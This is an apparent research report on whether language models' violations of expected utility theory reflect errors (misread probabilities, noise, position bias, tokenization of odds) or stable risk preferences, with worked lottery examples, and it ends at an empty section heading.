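# Numeracy errors and expected-utility violations in language models: telling mistakes from preferences

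## What counts as a violation, and where a choice can go wrong

Expected utility theory is the standard account, in economics and philosophy, of how to choose when outcomes are uncertain. Economists have tested it on people since the 1950s, largely by offering them gambles with stated odds and prizes. Researchers now put the same questions to large language models. *Revealed Rationality* (2026), a paper on scoring models by the consistency of their answers, cites tests that found widespread violations of the theory's basic rules, with fewer among models that reasoned longer before answering. A model that breaks the rules may have an unusual but stable attitude to risk, or it may have misread a number, multiplied incorrectly, or chosen an option because it was listed first.

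### Lotteries, expected value and expected utility

A lottery is an option that pays stated amounts with stated probabilities. "An 80% chance of 4,000, otherwise nothing" is a lottery, and so is a sure 3,000, which pays with probability 1. The expected value of a lottery is the sum of its payoffs, each multiplied by its probability. It is 0.8 × 4,000 + 0.2 × 0 = 3,200 for the first lottery and 3,000 for the second. A person or model that always chooses the option with the highest expected value is risk neutral.

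Plenty of people would take the sure 3,000 all the same, and expected utility theory has no quarrel with them. It replaces each payoff x with u(x), the utility or worth of that payoff to the chooser, and then takes the same weighted sum:

EU = p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + … + pₙu(xₙ)

Suppose u(x) is the square root of x. The sure 3,000 then has a utility of about 54.8, while the lottery has an expected utility of 0.8 × 63.2, or about 50.6. This chooser takes the sure amount, giving up 200 in expected value. The square root function is concave, so each further unit of money adds less utility than the one before. A chooser with a concave utility function is risk averse, meaning they prefer a lottery's expected value in cash to the lottery itself. This preference is consistent and does not violate expected utility theory, even though it departs from maximizing expected value.

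The usual measure of risk aversion is the certainty equivalent, the sure amount that a chooser finds exactly as good as a lottery. For the square-root chooser, the 80% chance of 4,000 has a certainty equivalent of 2,560, because the square root of 2,560 is about 50.6, the lottery's expected utility. In *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) estimated certainty equivalents for language models. They offered each model a choice between a 50% chance of 20 tokens in a game and sure amounts from 5 to 15 tokens, and found the point at which it switched. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 valued the gamble at 7.57 tokens, well below its expected value of 10. A chooser with the utility function u(x) = x^0.71 would give almost exactly the same figure, so the figure by itself is not evidence of an expected-utility violation. As Mikaelson and colleagues point out, it also can't be used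 to tell whether a model dislikes risk as such or values each extra token less. The newer GPT-5.6 valued the gamble at 9.49, which they count as perfect risk neutrality, presumably because the sure amounts rose in whole tokens and a risk-neutral model that takes the sure 10 in a tie would switch somewhere between 9 and 10.

Economists doubt that a curved utility function explains much of people's everyday caution about small stakes. If utility depends on total wealth, someone who declines modest gambles across a wide range of wealth must also decline enormous gambles on absurdly favourable terms. This problem doesn't arise if utility depends on the lottery's payoffs alone. From here on, this report uses a lenient definition of a violation, which is a set of choices that no single utility function over outcomes can produce under expected utility.

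### The independence axiom

In 1947 the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern proved that an expected utility formula fits a chooser's preferences exactly when those preferences satisfy four axioms. Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, tested language models on all four. Completeness means that the chooser can compare any two lotteries, and transitivity that the comparisons never run in a circle. Continuity means that if L is better than M and M better than N, some mixture of L and N is exactly as good as M. The remaining axiom, independence, is the one that experiments on gambles most often put under strain. For any lotteries L, M and N and any probability α above zero,

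L is at least as good as M if and only if αL + (1 − α)N is at least as good as αM + (1 − α)N.

Mixing the same third lottery into both options, in the same proportion, must not change which option is better. Two pairs of lotteries illustrate this. Each lottery pays either the amount shown or nothing.

| | Safer option | Riskier option |
|---|---|---|
| Pair 1 | 3,000 for sure | 80% chance of 4,000 |
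| Pair 2 | 25% chance of 3,000 | 20% chance of 4,000 |

Pair 2 is pair 1 with both probabilities divided by four. Put differently, it is a one-in-four chance of getting to play pair 1 and a three-in-four chance of getting nothing, so α is 0.25 and N is a payoff of zero. Take a chooser who prefers the sure 3,000 in pair 1. Under expected utility this means

u(3,000) > 0.8u(4,000) + 0.2u(0).

Multiply both sides by 0.25 and add 0.75u(0) to each:

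0.25u(3,000) + 0.75u(0) > 0.2u(4,000) + 0.8u(0).

The left side is now the expected utility of a 25% chance of 3,000, and the right side is that of a 20% chance of 4,000. The chooser must therefore take the 3,000 lottery in pair 2 as well. The same steps with the inequality reversed show that anyone who takes the 4,000 lottery in pair 1 must also take it in pair 2. This holds for any shape of u, so it applies whatever the chooser's attitude to risk.

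Two of the four ways to answer the two questions are consistent with expected utility (3,000 both times, or 4,000 both times), and two are not. Taking the sure 3,000 in pair 1 and the 20% chance of 4,000 in pair 2 is the common ratio effect. According to a 2023 review cited in *Robust Testing Of the Allais Paradox By Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations* (2026), 78% of 143 studies testing expected utility theory found evidence consistent with it. Only the combination of the two choices is a violation, and even that is weaker evidence than it seems when the chooser is exactly indifferent or chooses somewhat randomly.

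The effect belongs to a family of puzzles that goes back to the French economist Maurice Allais, who in 1953 described choices that conflict with independence. People have disagreed ever since about what such choices reveal about the chooser. *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (2026) contrasts two interpretations. The standard one is that the chooser's preferences violate independence. The philosopher Isaac Levi instead kept independence and explained the choices by allowing some options to be incomparable. Both interpretations attribute the choices to the chooser's preferences, but the cause may lie elsewhere.

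### Misunderstanding, objectives and optimization

In *When Are Decisions Improvable?*, the economists Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues (2026) examine when a well-informed outsider who shares a person's goals and calculates perfectly could choose better on that person's behalf. They divide human decisions into characterization, which is working out what the options are and what each leads to, and selection, which is picking one. Selection has two parts: the objectives by which the person ranks consequences, and the optimization that finds the best option by those objectives.

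In their notation, a chooser picks an action x from a set X. Given the available information I, each action gives a probability distribution F over consequences, and the function u ranks those distributions. The best choice is the x that maximizes u(F(· | x, I)). A choice can go wrong in several ways. The chooser may consider the wrong set of options (Z instead of X), have the wrong distribution in mind (G instead of F), or pursue a different objective (v instead of u). The chooser may also have all of these right and still fail to find or choose the best action.

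Bernheim and colleagues argue that wrong objectives, though easy to describe, are probably impossible to prove. It is hard to see what evidence could show that someone who understood every option and chose the best one by their own standards should have wanted something else. Their example is the claim that people drink too many sugary drinks because they give health too little weight. The ways of supporting this claim all involve showing that people overlook the health effects or hold false beliefs about them, which means they misunderstand the options. Bernheim and colleagues therefore look for errors in characterization and optimization, but not in objectives.

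The ranking function u in this scheme can be an expected utility, but it can also attach extra value to certainty. A chooser with the second kind of u can read both pairs correctly and, without making a mistake, take the sure 3,000 in pair 1 and the 20% chance of 4,000 in pair 2. Those choices violate expected utility, so a violation does not by itself show that the chooser made an error.

Bernheim and colleagues also prefer "improvable" to "mistaken", since a rough shortcut may be sensible for someone who finds calculation difficult, even though someone better at it would choose better. The same reasoning applies to a model that must answer with a single letter and no written working.

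### Reading, calculation and response errors in models

A practical way to classify a language model's errors is by where they enter between the printed lottery and the recorded answer. A reading error is mistaking a stated probability or payoff for a different one, which is a failure of characterization. A calculation error is reading the numbers correctly but combining or comparing them wrongly. Most calculation errors are failures of optimization, but the boundary is not sharp. Bernheim and colleagues allow that some people may need a lottery's average payoff to understand it at all, in which case a wrong average would count as misunderstanding. A response error is an answer that reflects option order, labels, random sampling or faulty answer extraction instead of the lotteries. Some response errors have no counterpart in Bernheim and colleagues' framework because the fault lies in the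 researcher's software.

A preference is a stable ranking of lotteries that holds when the chooser reads them correctly and gets any calculation right. Applied to a model, the word describes only a pattern in its answers, not what, if anything, the model wants.

A choice can go wrong because the model misreads a number. In *Belief Without Behavior* (2026), a study of models that simulate social interaction, the input listed one character's preferences as percentages on a scale that included negative values (one entry was −41.67%), so 50% was moderately positive. The model treated it as neutral, perhaps because 50% is the midpoint of the more familiar scale from 0 to 100. The task was not a lottery, but a model could misread a stated probability in the same way.

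*Calculation.* *Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Across Languages* (2025), a multilingual study of mathematical reasoning, illustrates this category with a solver that correctly sets up 3 × 7 but gets 22. It distinguishes this from misreading the problem, such as working out an area when the question asks for a perimeter. In *Numeracy in Large Language Models*, Ni (2026) separately measured how well GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 represent numbers and how well they calculate with them. All three were better at representing numbers, by an average of 0.19 on a scale from 0 to 1 for numbers of ordinary length and 0.27 for longer ones. Lotteries like those in the two pairs need only short multiplications, so these gaps probably overstate the risk of calculation errors there.

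A wrong answer does not always show whether a model misread the numbers or read them correctly and then used them wrongly. Models have sometimes answered that 9.11 is greater than 9.9. Ni classes this as a failure to represent the numbers, because models receive text in fragments and 11 looks larger than 9, but it could equally be a bad comparison of two numbers read correctly. In *Same Quantity, Different Answer*, Atta-Duncan (2026) found that Mistral Small 4's accuracy fell from 98.0% to 69.9% when word problems gave the same quantities in smaller units, such as 200 cm instead of 2 m. In 265 of the errors, the answer was off by an exact power of ten, and the model may have either misread the unit or skipped the conversion.

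*Response.* In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) asked twelve models to choose between investment portfolios labelled A and B. In some questions, the two portfolios were identical. A model can't prefer a portfolio to itself, so both labels should have had equal probability, but in nine of the twelve models one label had more than 95% of the probability on average. Every model still favoured a portfolio that offered both a higher return and a lower risk than the other, which suggests that labels matter mainly when the options are close.

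A habit of choosing by position can look like an attitude toward uncertainty. Tak and colleagues offered models a bet on an urn with known 50/50 odds or the same bet on an urn of unknown composition. One version of Olmo3-7B at first seemed indifferent between the two, but it was largely following the order in which the options appeared. In Atta-Duncan's experiment, the fault often lay in the scoring program, which rejected many correct answers because it did not recognize numbers written in the form 8.23 × 10³.

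One way to separate errors from preferences is to give the model a goal. In their test of independence, Tak and colleagues told the models to maximize monetary gain, then offered them choices such as a 67% chance of $30 (otherwise $10) or a 67% chance of $20 (otherwise $10). A model that picks the $20 lottery has made an error, whatever its attitude to risk. This method cannot show how a model ranks lotteries when it has not been given a goal.

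### How one misread probability produces a violation

The square-root chooser satisfies expected utility by construction. In pair 1 they take the sure 3,000, which has an expected utility of 54.8, over the gamble, which has 50.6. In pair 2 they take the 25% chance of 3,000, with an expected utility of 13.7, over the 20% chance of 4,000, with 12.6. They choose the 3,000 option both times, as independence requires.

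If the chooser misreads the 20% in pair 2 as 25%, perhaps by carrying over the figure from the other option, the 4,000 lottery seems to be worth 0.25 × 63.2, or 15.8, and the chooser picks it. The chooser has then taken the sure 3,000 in pair 1 and the 4,000 lottery in pair 2, which is exactly the common ratio effect. Someone who saw only these two answers could wrongly conclude that the chooser has a special preference for certainty.

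A much smaller error would be enough to reverse the choice in pair 2. Reading 20% as 22% raises the expected utility of the 4,000 lottery to 13.9, just above that of the alternative. Reversing the choice in pair 1 would require reading 80% as 87%. An error of a given number of percentage points is therefore more likely to reverse the choice in pair 2, where the probabilities are small and close together.

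Errors can also occur without causing a violation. If the same chooser reads 80% as 90% and 20% as 22%, they take the 4,000 lottery both times. A risk-neutral chooser would make the same choices, so there is no violation, but both choices are wrong by the first chooser's own utility function. Passing a test of independence is therefore weak evidence that a model has read the lotteries correctly.

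The remedy depends on the cause. Clearer wording may fix a misread probability, and a calculator may fix a multiplication error, after which the model's choices should be consistent with whatever utility function it has. Neither would remove a real preference for certainty, and changing that would mean changing the model. This is feasible, at least for ordinary risk aversion. Buchanan and Foster retrained a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, towards two chosen levels of risk aversion, and its choices closely matched the targets. Leaving violations alone also carries a risk. *Revealed Rationality* cites work in which researchers built sequences of trades that extract money from inconsistent models. But a researcher who treats every violation as an error will end up "correcting" some preferences. In the case of people, Bernheim and colleagues regard that as the worse mistake, because it can be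 used to justify overruling choices that had nothing wrong with them.

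## How errors can look like preferences

Misreading 20% as 25% once can produce one violation of expected utility. If an error recurs, the answers can form a pattern regular enough for a researcher to fit a risk attitude to them and predict the next answer. Misread probabilities, random choice, answers that drift toward the middle of a scale, and imprecise handling of amounts can all produce such patterns.

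### Misread probabilities

Economists who attribute expected-utility violations to preference often describe that preference with a probability-weighting function, w, which is central to the prospect theory Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979. The function replaces each probability with a decision weight, so a chance p of winning x, and otherwise nothing, is worth w(p)u(x) instead of pu(x). When researchers fit w to people's choices, it usually gives small probabilities too much weight and large ones too little.

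Someone who has no such preference but misreads p as p′ values the same lottery at p′u(x). If w(p) = p′ for every probability in the experiment, the two formulas are identical and so are the choices. Asking about more lotteries in the same format won't distinguish the preference from the error.

The economists Echenique and Tserenjigmid, in *Robust Testing Of the Allais Paradox By Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations*, simulate choosers with a common weighting function:

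w(p) = p^σ / (p^σ + (1 − p)^σ)^(1/σ)

With σ at 0.7, the weighting function gives 80% a weight of about 0.68, 25% a weight of 0.29 and 20% a weight of 0.26. If a risk-neutral chooser misreads the three probabilities as these figures, the gamble in pair 1 seems to be worth 0.68 × 4,000 = 2,720, so they take the sure 3,000. In pair 2 they compare 0.29 × 3,000 = 870 with 0.26 × 4,000 = 1,040 and take the 4,000 lottery. If they had read the probabilities correctly, they would have taken the 4,000 lottery both times. The misreading produces apparent caution in pair 1 and a common ratio effect across the two pairs, even though the chooser's utility is linear.

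Writing the same probabilities in different notations can help distinguish a weighting function from a misreading. A weighting function depends only on the probability, so 20%, 0.2 and "1 in 5" must all receive the weight w(0.2). A misreading may depend on the digits on the page. If the choices change when only the notation does, a weighting function cannot be the whole explanation. If the choices stay the same, both explanations remain possible, because a chooser could overestimate every small probability, whatever the notation.

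Consistent misreading of probabilities is more likely than occasional slips to look like a preference. Echenique and Tserenjigmid model a perceived probability as the true probability p plus an error. If the errors are independent and symmetric around zero, a chooser still picks the truly better option at least half the time. Asymmetric errors can push choices toward or away from the common ratio effect.

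### Random choice

People and language models may give different answers to the same question on different occasions. Economists often describe this with a logit rule, under which a chooser usually, but not always, takes the option with the higher expected utility:

P(safe) = 1 / (1 + e^(−λ(EU_safe − EU_risky)))

The precision λ sets how reliably the chooser picks the better option, from choosing at random when λ is zero to always picking it when λ is very high.

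With a precision of 0.5, the square-root chooser takes the sure 3,000 in pair 1 about 89% of the time, because its utility is 4.18 units higher. In pair 2 the safer option's utility is only 1.04 units higher, and the chooser takes it about 63% of the time. The share drops even though the underlying utilities satisfy independence exactly, because dividing both probabilities by four also divides the utility gap by four, while the noise stays the same size.

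If a researcher asks each question once, this chooser has a 33% chance of showing the common ratio effect and a 7% chance of showing the opposite violation. Noise alone produces this ratio of nearly five to one, but anyone who expects noise to produce both violations equally often could mistake the imbalance for a preference for certainty.

Symmetric noise around a single expected utility function cannot explain a majority that reverses when the probabilities are scaled down. When two options have equal expected utility, such noise gives each a 50% share of choices. Any positive gap puts the better option above 50%, and scaling the probabilities down shrinks the gap without reversing it. Even if pair 2 had divided the probabilities by forty, the safer option's share would have been about 51%. But Kahneman and Tversky found a reversal when they offered people these two pairs. In pair 1, 80%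 took the sure 3,000, and in pair 2, 65% took the 4,000 lottery.

Echenique and Tserenjigmid count a common ratio effect only where the majority switches. By this standard, 41% of the 143 earlier studies show the effect and 7% show the reverse. Under a looser standard, 78% did show the effect.

A majority reversal must have a cause other than symmetric noise, but that cause need not be a preference. Suppose the riskier option is always listed first, and the model's habit of choosing the first option has the same effect as adding 2 units to that option's utility. Under the logit rule, the model then chooses the safer option 75% of the time in pair 1 and 38% of the time in pair 2. The majority choice reverses even though the utility of each amount of money is still its square root. This is a realistic worry because Buchanan and Foster found that models strongly favour one label when two portfolios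 are identical.

Pooling answers from different choosers can also reverse the majority choice from one pair to the next. Suppose two thirds of a group prefer the safer option in both pairs, but choose it reliably in pair 1 and only half the time in pair 2. Everyone else reliably takes the riskier option in both. The safer option's share then falls from two thirds to one third, although nobody's preferences violate expected utility. This problem can affect averages over several models, but not repeated answers from one model to one prompt.

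The logit rule is also a contested way to add noise to expected utility. An alternative is to let the utility of each amount of money fluctuate. A chooser then takes a sure x over a chance p of y when u(x) + ε₁ > p(u(y) + ε₂), where the ε terms are the fluctuations. Scaling down the probabilities multiplies both sides by the same number, which cancels. The shares in the two pairs should therefore be equal, and a drop from 89% to 63% would count against expected utility. Echenique and Tserenjigmid prefer this version on theoretical grounds, partly because logit-type noise can make a chooser take an option that is worse in every respect. Researchers try to determine which version suits a language model by fitting noise models to repeated choices.

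Some economists have tried to avoid the problem by asking for valuations instead of choices. For the square-root chooser, an 80% chance of 4,000 is as good as a sure 2,560, and a 20% chance of 4,000 is as good as a 25% chance of 2,560. Expected utility requires the two valuations to match, whatever the utility function. In *Distinguishing Common Ratio Preferences from Common Ratio Effects Using Paired Valuation Tasks*, McGranaghan, Nielsen and colleagues (2024) asked 900 people questions of this kind and found no systematic preference behind the common ratio effect. They also gave the same people paired choices and showed that noise could generate the effect in those who had no such preference.

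Noise can distort valuations too. Suppose the square-root chooser misjudges the utility of each gamble by 5 units, too high or too low with equal probability. Converting utility back into money requires squaring it, which enlarges the high errors more than the low ones, so the average answer to the first question is 2,585. In the second question, the chooser receives the amount with only a 25% chance, so the error is multiplied by four before squaring and the average rises to 2,960. The gap between the two averages looks like a common ratio effect. McGranaghan and colleagues acknowledge this weakness of averages. They also compare which of the two answers is larger, a test that depends on how the errors in the two answers are related.

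Failing to find a majority reversal is also weak evidence against a weighting preference. Echenique and Tserenjigmid simulated a chooser with a real weighting preference on 3,645 combinations of amounts and probabilities, and only 383 produced a reversal. In most of the others, one option was so much better that the weighting didn't change the choice.

### Answers near the middle of the scale

Many experiments ask for a value on a scale instead of a choice. Suppose the scale runs from 0 to 25, the lottery pays 25 with probability p, and the respondent is risk neutral. Four fifths of their answers are exactly right, and the rest are random numbers spread evenly over the scale. The random answers average 12.50, so the overall mean is

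0.8 × 25p + 0.2 × 12.50.

A 10% chance of winning 25 has an expected value of 2.50, but the mean answer is 4.50. For a 90% chance, the mean answer is 20.50 instead of 22.50. The same arithmetic applies to losses on a scale from −25 to 0.

| Lottery | Expected value | Mean answer | Apparent attitude |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% chance of winning 25 | 2.50 | 4.50 | Risk seeking |
| 90% chance of winning 25 | 22.50 | 20.50 | Risk averse |
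| 10% chance of losing 25 | −2.50 | −4.50 | Risk averse |
| 90% chance of losing 25 | −22.50 | −20.50 | Risk seeking |

This is the fourfold pattern, which Tversky and Kahneman documented in people in 1992. Prospect theory explains it with a weighting function. Fitting such a function to the mean answers would give w(p) = 0.8p + 0.1, so 10% would get a weight of 0.18 and 90% a weight of 0.82.

Using medians offers some protection against these errors. In this example they stay at 2.50 and 22.50 because most answers are correct, but they would move if the respondent shaded every answer toward the middle instead of occasionally answering at random. Changing the scale is a better check, because a stable attitude to risk should not depend on the scale's range. If the scale ran from 0 to 50 while the lottery still paid 25, the mean answers would be 7.00 and 23.00, and the respondent would seem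 risk seeking at both probabilities.

Midpoint pull can also hide a risk attitude. In Mikaelson and colleagues' test, the middle of the list of sure amounts was also the gamble's expected value, so a model that chose at random would look roughly risk neutral. Any such noise in GPT-4.1's answers would have made the model appear less risk averse than it was. Midpoint pull has since become central to a dispute over riskless copies, which are tasks that look like lotteries but pay their expected value for certain.

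### Imprecise amounts

In the scale example, the noise was separate from the correct valuation. Khaw, Li and Woodford argue in *Cognitive Imprecision and Small-Stakes Risk Aversion* (2020) that noise can enter earlier, when a chooser turns a number into a sense of its size. In their model, this noise produces risk aversion even with a linear utility function.

The model draws on research into how people judge quantities. Someone who glances at two clouds of dots can tell 10 from 20 about as well as 50 from 100, because accuracy depends mainly on the ratio between the two numbers. There is evidence that people also have a rough sense of magnitude for written numbers, even though they know the exact digits. Khaw and colleagues propose that people often rely on this rough sense when they judge a gamble without calculating.

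Take a choice between a sure amount C and a probability p of winning X. The chooser forms an internal impression of each amount, which follows a normal distribution centred on the logarithm of the true figure:

r_X ~ N(log X, ν²) and r_C ~ N(log C, ν²)

The parameter ν measures the imprecision. Because the scale is logarithmic, the typical error is the same percentage of every amount.

The chooser also knows roughly what amounts to expect. The model represents this by a prior distribution in which the logarithm of an amount has mean μ and variance σ². The best estimate combines the impression with the prior, much as a sensible person discounts a surprising reading from a poor thermometer. The estimates are

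E[X | r_X] = e^(α + βr_X) and E[C | r_C] = e^(α + βr_C), with β = σ²/(σ² + ν²),

where α is a constant that depends on the prior and the noise. Perfect precision gives β = 1. Any noise brings β below 1 and pulls the estimates toward the typical amount.

The chooser wants only to maximize expected money, so they take the gamble when p times the estimate of X exceeds the estimate of C. Taking logarithms and cancelling α leaves

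r_X − r_C > (1/β) log(1/p).

The difference between the impressions is itself normally distributed, with mean log(X/C) and variance 2ν². The probability of taking the gamble is therefore

Φ[(log(X/C) − (1/β) log(1/p)) / (√2 ν)],

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The chooser takes the gamble exactly half the time when X/C = (1/p)^(1/β). A fair bet has X/C = 1/p. Since 1/β is greater than 1, the chooser needs better than fair odds and so looks risk averse.

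*Risk Aversion as a Perceptual Bias* (Khaw, Li and Woodford, 2017), an earlier version of the paper, fits the model to the choices of a person in a 1951 experiment who could keep 5 cents or take a 50% chance of a larger prize. With σ at 0.25 and ν at 0.08, β is about 0.91. A prize twice as large as the sure amount then seems, on a typical trial, only 1.88 times as large. Half of 1.88 is less than 1, so a fair bet seems worse than the sure amount. The formula predicts indifference at a prize of 10.7 cents, about 7% above the fair prize of 10 cents, in line with the person's choices. With the 2020 version's slightly different values (0.26 and 0.07), the prediction is about 10.5 cents.

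The same formula can produce the square-root chooser's choice in pair 1. If σ is 0.25 and ν is 0.2, a chooser who cares only about expected money would need a prize of about 4,330 for an 80% chance of it to seem as good as a sure 3,000. They usually take the sure amount when the prize is 4,000.

To test the model, Khaw and colleagues gave 20 students several hundred choices each. The gamble always had a 58% chance of paying, and the sure amounts ran from $5.55 to $31.40. The researchers avoided round numbers so that the students would not treat the questions as arithmetic exercises. The model predicts that choices depend on the ratio X/C, not the size of the stakes. The students' choices nearly matched this prediction, although the curve for the largest sure amount was flatter than the others. The model also fitted the choices better than expected utility with a curved utility function and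 separate random noise.

In the model, one source of imprecision produces both randomness and risk aversion, so people who choose more erratically should also look more risk averse. A theory in which the two have separate causes does not predict this link, which generally appeared in this experiment. Both measures came from the same fitted curve, so estimation error might have created part of the link. A replication cited by Khaw and colleagues is more convincing, because performance on a separate task of comparing quantities predicted both randomness and risk aversion.

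The model also applies to probabilities. If the chooser has a noisy impression of the odds and pulls it toward a prior centred on 50%, the result resembles a weighting function. One version, with a β of 0.7 for probabilities, gives 10% a weight of about 0.18 and 90% a weight of 0.82. Random answers on the scale from 0 to 25 produced almost exactly these weights, and a real weighting preference could too.

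*Cognitive Imprecision and Stake-Dependent Risk Attitudes* (Khaw, Li and Woodford, 2022) cites evidence that favours noise over a fixed preference for how to weight probabilities. Departures from risk neutrality grow when experimenters make the probabilities harder to grasp and shrink when people can first watch several draws from the lottery. Similar biases appear when people estimate proportions with no gamble involved.

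It is harder to tell where the noise enters. If every lottery in an experiment pays the same prize, expected value is proportional to the probability, so noise in reading the probability predicts the same answers as exact reading followed by noise in the expected value. Khaw and colleagues separated these explanations by varying prizes and probabilities independently. A model with noise in each number fitted much better than one with noise in the expected value, and adding noise in judging amounts on the answer scale improved the fit further. A test of a language model would need the same design to tell these kinds of noise apart.

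Imprecise coding is not clearly either a reading error or a calculation error. Khaw and colleagues allow that a person may be able to repeat every amount correctly and still choose from a vague sense of its size, so a comprehension check could miss the problem. The evidence for that vague sense comes from people, but the algebra applies to any chooser that handles amounts with noise proportional to their size and whose estimates lean toward typical values. Whether a given language model does this is an open question.

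### Why choices alone cannot settle the matter

Each of these errors could also be explained as a preference. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that behaviour alone, however much of it we observe, cannot show which explanation is right. They were studying how a machine could learn people's goals by watching them, but the argument applies to any agent.

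Armstrong and Mindermann split an agent into a reward function R, which describes its goals, and a planner P, which turns those goals into actions and contains all the agent's mistakes. The planner's output is a policy π, which specifies the agent's action in every possible situation. A pair (P, R) explains the agent if P(R) = π. They assume that the observer already knows the whole policy, so further observation would add no information.

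Any reward function is compatible with that policy, because it can be paired with a planner that ignores its input and always produces π. A complete record of a model's choices between lotteries therefore excludes no utility function unless the researcher assumes something about the model's errors.

Such a planner seems contrived, and the natural response is to prefer simpler explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that generates it. They then construct three degenerate pairs, which fit every action but are useless as explanations:

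- A planner that always produces π, with a reward of zero for everything.
- A planner that always takes the most rewarding action, with a reward of 1 for whatever the agent in fact does and 0 for anything else.
- A planner that always takes the least rewarding action, with the rewards of the previous pair made negative.

These degenerate pairs are simple because each can be built from the simplest explanation that fits the behaviour. One brief instruction runs that explanation's planner on its reward function to produce π, and a few more turn π into any of them. Each pair is therefore at most slightly more complex than the simplest explanation. This assumes a programming language in which such basic operations are short, since one could invent a language that made any chosen explanation look simple.

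We can similarly reverse the reward function in the true explanation. If we also alter the planner to reverse the rewards again before using them, the behaviour is unchanged and the program is barely longer. We therefore cannot use simplicity to distinguish an agent that pursues a goal imperfectly from one that pursues the opposite goal and makes the opposite mistakes.

Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that a sensible account of a person is much more complex than the degenerate pairs, because it has to specify the size of every bias. One of their reasons is that people disagree about what counts as a mistake, including in Allais's puzzle. The result about opposite goals does not depend on this conjecture.

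Several combinations of preferences and errors could lead a model to take the sure 3,000 in pair 1 and the 4,000 lottery in pair 2. It may have a weighting preference and read both pairs correctly. It may have square-root utility and misread 20% as 25%, or be risk neutral and misread all three probabilities. It could also prefer less money and reliably choose the option it likes least. To choose among these explanations, a researcher needs assumptions about goals or rationality that observation cannot supply, which Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions. Each control that researchers use to separate errors from preferences relies on at least one such assumption.

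| Control | Added assumption |
|---|---|
| Rewriting a probability | Preferences depend on the probability and not on its notation |
| Comprehension check | A model that answers a separate question about a lottery correctly also reads it correctly when choosing |
| Dominance test | More money is better than less |
| Riskless copy | Attitudes to risk have no effect where there is no risk, and the same errors occur in the lottery and the copy |
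| Supplying the calculation | A correct expected value repairs the arithmetic and leaves the preference alone |
| Swapping the options | Preferences do not depend on position |
| Fitting a noise model | Random errors have the form that the researcher has chosen |

Without these assumptions, the controls would only add more behaviour to explain. For instance, a model's answer to a comprehension check is part of its policy, and a degenerate planner can reproduce it as easily as any other answer. Few people would dispute the assumption that more money is better than less, but it is much less obvious that errors carry over unchanged from a lottery to its riskless copy.

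One could also look at how the agent reaches its choice. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a poker player, Alice, who calls a bet. One program for Alice estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls when it is high. Another assesses the opponent's behaviour and calls when she is likely to lose, because she wants to flatter him. Both programs call in this hand, but reading the code would show which goal she has, provided that the variables mean what their names suggest. A language model's written reasoning offers similar evidence, but it may not describe the process that produced the answer.

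## Reading the probability: percentages, fractions, frequencies, odds and words

Expected utility theory treats a probability as a number, whatever its notation. A language model receives it as text, so "a 25% chance", "a probability of 0.25" and "odds of 3 to 1 against" are different inputs for the same lottery. Format invariance means giving the same answer to all exactly equivalent versions. It is easy to test, because a researcher only has to change a few characters and knows in advance that the answer should stay the same.

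### From digits to tokens

Before a model processes text, a program called a tokenizer splits it into fragments, or tokens. *Number Cookbook* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of basic number skills, describes the main ways tokenizers split numbers. GPT-2's tokenizer splits them at irregular points, Llama 2's makes each digit a token, and GPT-4's and Llama 3's take up to three digits at a time from the left.

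Under the three-digit scheme, 0.25 would typically become "0", "." and "25"; 25% would become "25" and "%"; and 1/4 would become "1", "/" and "4". "1 in 4" and "3 to 1 against" mix digits with words, and "unlikely" has no digits. The tokens don't show that these expressions are equal or nearly equal, so the model has to learn this from its training text.

One notation can also cause errors that another avoids. Suppose two lotteries pay with probabilities of 0.3 and 0.25. The last tokens are "3" and "25", and a model that compares them would judge 0.25 to be larger, the same mistake that Ni describes with 9.11 and 9.9. With 30% and 25%, comparing the tokens gives the right order. A lottery experiment that used decimals could therefore produce reversals that would not occur with percentages.

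It is unclear how best to split numbers into tokens. Yang and colleagues trained small models from scratch on arithmetic and found that one token per digit worked best. Reddy, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), in *1,729 vs. १७२९*, a study of numeral scripts and number formats, found the opposite association in finished commercial and open models, where accuracy fell as the number of tokens per digit rose. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the only one of their large models known to receive every digit separately, did worst with formatted numbers. Finished models differ in much besides their tokenizers, so this comparison is weak evidence about the cause. Yang and colleagues' result may not apply to commercial models either, because they trained each small model on a single task.

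### Converting odds

Odds of 3 to 1 against mean three losses for every win. That makes four cases in all, one of them a win, so the probability is 1/4. In general, odds of a to b against give

p = b / (a + b).

The typical mistake in reading odds is to divide one number by the other, so that 3 to 1 against becomes 1/3 instead of 1/4. This turns every probability p into p/(1 − p). It raises 20% to 25% and 50% to 100%, so an even bet looks certain. The mistake hardly matters for long shots, since 99 to 1 against becomes 1/99 instead of 1/100.

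In odds, pair 2 offers 3,000 at 3 to 1 against or 4,000 at 4 to 1 against. A risk-neutral chooser who converts correctly compares 750 with 800 and takes the 4,000 lottery. With the slip, both lotteries seem worth 1,000. If the larger prize were 3,900, the correct values would be 750 and 780, but the slip would give 1,000 and 975, and the chooser would switch to the safer option. Offered pair 1 in percentages, with an 80% chance of 3,900 or a sure 3,000, the same chooser would take the gamble. Taking the riskier option in pair 1 and the safer one in pair 2 is the reverse of the common ratio effect, and here it comes entirely from a faulty conversion.

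Odds also have a direction. "4 to 1 on" means 80% and "4 to 1 against" means 20%, but "4 to 1" alone could mean either. Odds of "1 to 4" in favor are a probability of 1 in 5, not 1 in 4.

No published experiment appears to have offered models the same lottery in odds and in another notation. Mikaelson and colleagues reworded a 50% gamble as a decimal and as "5 in 10", among other variants, but not as odds. We therefore don't know whether current models make this mistake when they choose between lotteries.

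### Correct answers and invariant answers

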